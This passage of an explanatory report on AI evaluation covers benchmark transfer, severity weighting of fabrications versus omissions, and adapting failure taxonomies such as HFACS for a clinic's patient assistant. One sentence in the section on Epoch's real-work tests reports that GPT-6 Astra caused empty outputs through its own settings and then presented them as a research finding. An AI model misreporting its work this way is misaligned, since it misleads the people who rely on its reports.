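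However, much of the correlation comes from comparing very unequal models. Newer models tend to beat older ones at everything, so a sample covering several years will show strong correlations even if models of the same age have different strengths. Krakauer acknowledges this problem. In a separate analysis of four benchmarks, the general factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models from early 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those from September 2024 onwards. The later group had only four models, too few to confirm a decline.

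The factor may also be weaker for some kinds of task. *DEPART* (2026), a study of performance in many languages, found that the choice of model explained 66.7% of the variation in scores on tests of language understanding. But a model's strength on one reasoning benchmark did not carry over to others, which covered mathematics, common sense and working out what a pronoun refers to. In medicine, the 2025 version of NOHARM found that scores on general benchmarks correlated moderately with overall safety but not significantly with completeness.

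*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) examined whether common-sense test scores predict performance on related tasks beyond what general ability explains. After the researchers controlled for model size, developer family and other benchmark scores, none of the relationships remained statistically significant. The sample was small, so the study could have missed real relationships. The common-sense scores did improve predictions for some tasks in tests on new model families.

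*Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) recommends checking the correlation between two benchmarks before using one to estimate ability on the other, unless they were clearly designed to measure the same thing. Most of the ten benchmarks in its main comparison correlated strongly. One exception was BoolQ, whose scores are noisy because each question has only two possible answers.

### From an index to real work

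A buyer choosing between two leading models needs more information than a general factor provides. Even when two benchmarks correlate at 0.82, one accounts for only about two-thirds of the variation in the other (0.82² = 0.67). The remaining third can decide a comparison between close models, though it may matter little when one model is far stronger.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put GPT-6 Astra at 166 on this index and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. Small gaps on the index may also not last, since Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave Fable 5.1 a score of 166 in *The Epoch Brief*.

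In October 2026, Epoch also tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would set for an employee. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than on open-ended ones. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on answer length that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

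In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six newer models on Epoch's tasks. All six also fell short of the employee standard, including the two at the top of the index.

A model with a top score on the index may therefore still be unable to do a particular job unaided. The index compares models with one another but doesn't measure whether their work is good enough for an employer to use. Epoch's own tests, though, are a weak basis for choosing between models that perform similarly, because they consist of a few tasks from one organisation. With 11 equally weighted tasks, as in October, a single task can change a model's average by up to nine points.

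The best model overall can also be a poor choice for one kind of professional work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks in 11 domains, including law, finance, biology and cybersecurity. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly in software engineering. Realistic tasks therefore do not solve the problem of transfer, because a law firm still has to ask whether its work resembles Epoch's tasks, the *GDPx* tasks or neither.

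### The same failures, opposite rankings

A test can mislead even if its categories fit the new domain and every measured rate carries over exactly. Suppose two models have these failure rates in both law and medicine:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with an omission | 10% | 4% |
| Cases with a fabrication | 2% | 6% |

To combine these into one score, an evaluator has to decide how bad each failure is. Let $w_o$ and $w_f$ be the weights for an omission and a fabrication, and let $o$ and $f$ be the number of each per 100 cases:

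$$\text{penalty} = w_o\,o + w_f\,f$$

A law firm might count a fabrication as three times as bad as an omission, because a court can sanction a lawyer over a single invented case. A hospital worried about missing warnings might do the reverse. Lower penalties are better:

| Weighting | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both count equally | 10 + 2 = 12 | 4 + 6 = 10 | B |
| Fabrication counts three times as much | 10 + 6 = 16 | 4 + 18 = 22 | A |
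| Omission counts three times as much | 30 + 2 = 32 | 12 + 6 = 18 | B |

Each model behaves the same way in all three rows, and only the weights change. The two models tie when a fabrication is 1.5 times as bad as an omission. Model A is better for anyone who sets the ratio higher, and Model B for anyone who sets it lower.

A general test that counts failures implicitly gives every type of failure equal weight. Model B would rank first for both buyers. That suits the hospital, but the law firm would get a model that invents three times as many sources as the other. If the test reported only the totals of 12 and 10, the firm could not correct the mistake, because it would not know how many failures were fabrications.

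The right choice also depends on what happens after the model answers. Suppose the law firm adds a database check that catches half of each model's fabrications. Model A's fabrication rate falls to 1% and Model B's to 3%. If fabrications still count three times as much, both models have a penalty of 13, and the firm could reasonably choose the cheaper one.

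## How can an evaluator decide what to reuse and what to rebuild?

Suppose a group of clinics is about to launch an assistant that answers patients' questions about symptoms and medicines. The clinics' evaluation team already sorts the mistakes of a general office chatbot into ErrorAtlas's 17 categories. The team could use the same list for the new assistant, write a medical list from scratch, or keep some categories and replace others.

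Rebuilding every category would make it hard to compare the two systems, or to compare the clinics' results with anyone else's, but some local failures would have no useful name if the evaluator only reused existing categories. For example, ErrorAtlas gives the same label to an answer that doesn't say when to call an ambulance and one that lacks a required heading. Accident investigators have faced this choice since the early 2000s, and their experience suggests keeping the broad categories and being careful with the detailed ones.

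### A list that left aviation

Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann designed the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) to classify the human causes of accidents in US military aviation. The standard version has 19 categories on four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions that make them more likely (such as fatigue or noise), unsafe supervision, and organisational influences. These categories describe causes of human error, so they wouldn't suit a chatbot's answers, but their history shows which parts of a classification tend to carry over to a new field.

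Investigators have adapted HFACS for hospitals, mines, ships and railways. In *Application of a human error framework to conduct train accident/incident investigations*, Reinach and Viale (2006) modified it for US rail yards, then applied it to six accidents. In *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) Applications in Transportation Human Factors*, Lv, Yang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 15 years of such work. Investigators typically redefined categories, reorganised sub-categories, added levels for regulation or the environment, and linked HFACS to their field's safety systems.

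For example, Jalali, Habibi and colleagues (2024), in *A novel framework for human factors analysis and classification system for medical errors*, asked 15 experts to rate 36 possible categories. The experts kept all four supervision categories and the three basic types of error. They added a category for patient-related factors and a fifth level for laws and national shortages, which no single hospital controls.

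Jalali and colleagues then applied the new list to 180 medical incidents and tested which categories on neighbouring levels tended to occur together. Of 124 pairs, 17 had a statistically significant link, including several with new categories. Chance alone would produce about six significant links at the 5% threshold they used, so some of the 17 may not be real. The coders settled their disagreements by discussion, so the study doesn't show how consistently people would use the list independently.

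*Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell, 2015) reviewed 14 studies of how consistently raters apply HFACS and judged agreement acceptable in most of them. Agreement was higher when raters had more training and when the list of categories stayed close to the original. Two of the three reviewers had created HFACS, and Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, disputed their reading of the evidence in a letter to the journal.

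Much of the dispute concerned a US military version with 147 extra "nanocodes", detailed codes below the main categories. Burnham argued that raters reached high overall agreement mainly by rejecting codes that obviously did not apply. For example, if two raters each choose three of the 147 codes for an accident and have none in common, they still agree on the 141 codes that neither chose, or 96% of their decisions.

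Shappell replied that the nanocodes were to blame and that HFACS itself was sound. Shappell thought the Air Force should have cut the number of codes instead of giving up the system for some types of ground accident. But agreement can also be low on the original categories. *A Human Factors Approach for Identifying Latent Failures in Healthcare Settings* (Cohen, 2017) lists a study of air traffic incidents in which controllers agreed on only 36.1% of classifications and human factors specialists on 34.5%. Those raters had trained themselves from a workbook. In Cohen's own three hospital datasets, trained analysts reached kappas of 0.635 to 0.680.

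Better training may explain much of this gap, although the incidents differed too. In *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, Ergai, Cohen and colleagues controlled the material better by giving 125 trained safety professionals the same 95 causes to classify. However, they chose causes with clear descriptions, so their results are weaker evidence about the ambiguous cases that investigators meet in practice.

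Cohen's hospital work also shows the benefit of a shared list. Conditions that make unsafe acts more likely were the most common problem in two cardiac operating rooms and a trauma centre, but the mix differed. If each hospital had used its own categories, Cohen could not have compared them directly.

### Labelling the clinics' failures

The team should start with a random sample of conversations rather than complaints alone, because patients rarely notice a missing warning. Clinicians then mark each answer as acceptable or failed before anyone looks at the list of categories.

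This order matters because a list of possible failures can make a reader too ready to find one. Cemri and colleagues had language models predict whether an agent had solved a maths problem. When the models had to check the agent's work against a failure list, code by code, their accuracy fell by 0.13 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. They found real faults in the agent's working and predicted failure even when the final answer was right. Clinicians may be less prone to this, but deciding first whether there was a failure adds no work.

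To collect 150 failures, the team has to review about 750 answers if one in five fails, or 3,000 if one in twenty fails. The review therefore takes more work as the assistant improves.

Next, the team gives each failure an ErrorAtlas label or the label "other", with a one-sentence description in both cases. A language model can do a first pass cheaply by following the ErrorMap procedure but skipping the stage that drafts new categories, as *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* suggests. Suppose the 150 failures come out like this:

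| Label from the old list | Failures | What the descriptions show | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing required element | 54 | 19 lack advice on when to seek urgent care, 13 lack a warning about a drug or allergy, 22 lack something minor | Split |
| Factual error | 27 | 9 give outdated advice, 6 give a wrong dose, 12 make other false statements | Split |
| Specification misinterpretation | 21 | The assistant misread the question | Keep |
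| Remaining old categories | 30 | Mostly formatting faults and irrelevant content | Keep |
| Other | 18 | 8 reassure the patient without good reason, 6 forget something the patient said earlier, 4 are one-offs | Add two categories |

Eighteen failures, or 12%, do not fit any category on the old list. Given the sample size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 18%. There is no agreed limit above which a list has failed, and a low figure can mislead because labellers may force an unusual failure into a familiar category, as could have happened in Meng and colleagues' threat intelligence study. The pattern among the failures is more informative than the total. The eight cases of false reassurance probably justify a new category, even though 18 unrelated failures would not.

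In this example, 81 of the 150 failures have a correct label that is too broad to be useful, which is a larger problem than the failures in "other". The team should split a category when its members need different fixes or differ greatly in harm. By that test, the old list works unchanged for only 51 failures, about a third of the total, even though it supplied a label for 88%.

Splitting doesn't always mean inventing. Medical researchers already use categories for outdated advice and wrong doses, and the clinics could borrow their definitions.

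### How many failures are enough?

If a category accounts for a share $p$ of all failures, a random sample of $n$ failures misses it entirely with this probability:

$$P(\text{missed}) = (1-p)^n$$

For a category behind 2% of failures and a sample of 150, this is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%. The risk rises quickly for rarer categories:

| Category's share of failures | Chance that a sample of 150 misses it | Sample needed to cut that chance to 5% |
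|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05% | 59 |
| 2% | 5% | 149 |
| 1% | 22% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 47% | 598 |

These figures are for one category at a time. If ten categories each account for 2% of failures, a sample of 150 has about a 39% chance of missing at least one. Finding a category once may also not be enough to define it, and the same sample has roughly a 42% chance of containing no more than two examples of a category with a 2% share.

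A random sample is a poor way to find rare but dangerous failures. If telling people with chest pain to wait until morning makes up 0.5% of the assistant's failures, the team has only about an even chance of seeing it in the sample. The team should also write test questions about known emergencies, and keep those results separate from the random sample so they don't distort the failure rates.

The table requires a guess about how common a missing category is. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the sample instead:

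$$\text{share of failures in unseen categories} \approx \frac{N_1}{n}$$

Here $N_1$ is the number of categories that appear exactly once. This works because a failure's category would be new to someone who had seen only the other 149 failures if and only if it appeared once in the sample. If six of the 150 failures meet this condition, then about six in every 150 future failures should also be of a new kind.

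In the clinics' sample, each of the four one-offs counts as its own category. Suppose two of the old categories also appear only once. The estimate is then 6/150, or 4%, so about four of the next 100 failures would belong to categories the team has not seen. Counting "other" as a single category would have lowered the estimate to 2/150, or 1.3%, and made the list look more complete than it is.

The estimate is rough because there are so few one-offs. It also doesn't measure how harmful the unseen failures are, and it assumes that future failures will come from the same assistant and the same kinds of patients.

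### Can a few examples be enough?

For some purposes, apparently yes. Cemri and colleagues used their AdaMAST system to write failure lists for graduate-level maths from 5, 10, 20 and 40 agent traces. They then used each list to guide a program that redesigned the agents, and tested the result on 30 problems:

| Traces used to write the list | Categories | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 18 |
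| 10 | 17 | 18 |
| 20 | 16 | 15 |
| 40 | 21 | 17 |
| No list | – | About 14 |

Even the list built from five traces beat no list. But the best and worst lists' scores differ by only three problems, each worth 3.3 percentage points. When Cemri and colleagues repeated their main experiment on this benchmark with four random seeds, scores varied by about four to six points. The dip at 20 traces is therefore weak evidence that more traces hurt, and the results as a whole don't show that more traces help.

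They also don't firmly establish that a short list helps. In the repeated experiment, the search without a list averaged 60%, equal to the best score in the table. The two experiments may differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that the 14 problems solved without a list could partly reflect an unlucky run.

In another test, the language model Qwen3.5-27B predicted whether agents had solved maths problems. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5, it scored 0.900 without a list, and 0.900, 0.917, 0.925 and 0.917 with lists written from 5, 10, 20 and 40 runs. Neither having a list nor the number of runs used to write it made much difference.

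A failure list can be good enough to guide improvements but too incomplete for counting failures. If a failure appears in one trace in ten, a sample of five traces has a 59% chance of missing it. The clinics could reasonably start fixing problems after reading a few dozen failures, but they would need the larger sample to tell their managers how often each failure occurs.

### Writing and testing the new categories

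Two clinicians now independently label the same 60 failures, 18 from "other" and 42 from the rest. They agree easily on forgotten information, because they can check whether the patient mentioned being pregnant earlier in the conversation. They have more trouble agreeing on false reassurance. One clinician marks nine cases and the other marks seven, but they agree on only four of the 12 cases that either of them marked.

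As with the military nanocodes, high overall agreement could hide this, so the team needs to check each category separately.

When the clinicians compare notes, they find that one of them counted any comforting phrase. They agree to count only failures in which the assistant says a symptom is harmless without having the information needed to rule out a serious cause. Eight of the failures meet this narrower definition. The clinicians should then test the definition on failures they haven't discussed, and run the checks that Beesetty recommends before comparing rates.

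Jalali and colleagues' method is a useful model for deciding which categories to keep. Their experts rated each candidate privately from 1 to 9, met to discuss the results, and rated the revised list again. A category was kept only if its median rating was at least 7 and at least 70% of the experts rated it 7 or higher.

During discussion, the panel decided that "organisational culture" overlapped with patient safety culture, and support for it fell from 93% to 26%. A category can be important and still add nothing to a list if another category already covers it. "Situational violations", which the panel added during the process, passed the cutoff with the support of 11 of 15 experts (73%) and would have failed with one vote fewer. The clinics should record narrow decisions like this so that they can revisit them.

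Expert opinion works best alongside local cases. *Development of an HFACS-based risk assessment indicator system for unplanned endotracheal extubation* covers breathing tubes that come out by accident in intensive care. It drew its candidate risks from HFACS, published research and past cases at the researchers' own institution. For a patient assistant, the expert panel should probably include nurses, pharmacists and patients as well as doctors.

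The same panel can set severity weights by judging how many misread questions would be as bad as one case of false reassurance. If the answer is five, the eight cases of false reassurance count as 40 and outweigh the 21 misread questions. Under the old list, the cases of false reassurance would have been less than half of a miscellaneous group that nobody had a clear reason to fix.

### When a list expires

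A list of failure categories can become outdated as the system improves, as AdaMAST's did in the olympiad experiment. By the 92nd round of redesign, 12 of the 28 failure codes in use midway through the run had stopped appearing. Total failure, weighted by severity, had fallen by 23%, but the number of labels per round stayed about the same, so the label count alone would not have shown the improvement.

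Cemri and colleagues also compared the original agents with the final design on 655 problems. The final design had about half as many failures overall. Format violations fell from 16 to none, but wrong final answers from a checking agent rose from none to eight.

The clinics should therefore draw a new sample whenever they change the underlying model, add web search or open the assistant to a new group of patients. If the share of failures labelled "other" rises, the list needs revising. Updating the list too often also causes problems, so it helps to number the versions. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (DoD HFACS) version 8.0* (2022) is a single list for all the department's occupational groups, and a joint safety council approves the revisions.

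A failure category with no recent cases may still occur, but rarely. A failure that turns up in one monthly review in ten has a 28% chance of not appearing for a whole year. Keeping such categories on the list with a count of zero is safer, so that the team will notice if they come back.

### Keeping the old results comparable

The clinics can avoid much of the work of rebuilding by placing the new categories under the old ones. "No urgent-care advice" and "missing drug warning" both go under "missing required element", along with the minor omissions. The total for that broad category is still 54, which the team can compare with the office chatbot's, while the clinicians work from the detailed counts. Most local categories can probably fit under an existing one, as nearly all of AdaMAST's categories for the TRAIL traces did.

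New categories without a parent are more likely to invalidate a comparison. Suppose labellers now put five borderline answers under "false reassurance" instead of calling them factual errors. The count of factual errors falls from 27 to 22, although the assistant has not improved. The team can measure this effect by labelling the clinics' 150 failures twice, once with the old list and once with the new one.

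How much of this work is worthwhile depends on what the clinics need to decide. If they only want to know which of two assistants omits less, they can keep the broad list and have clinicians judge what counts as an omission. If they want to repair the assistant they already have, their engineers won't be able to tell from "missing required element" whether to add a drug-interaction check or a rule about when to call an ambulance.
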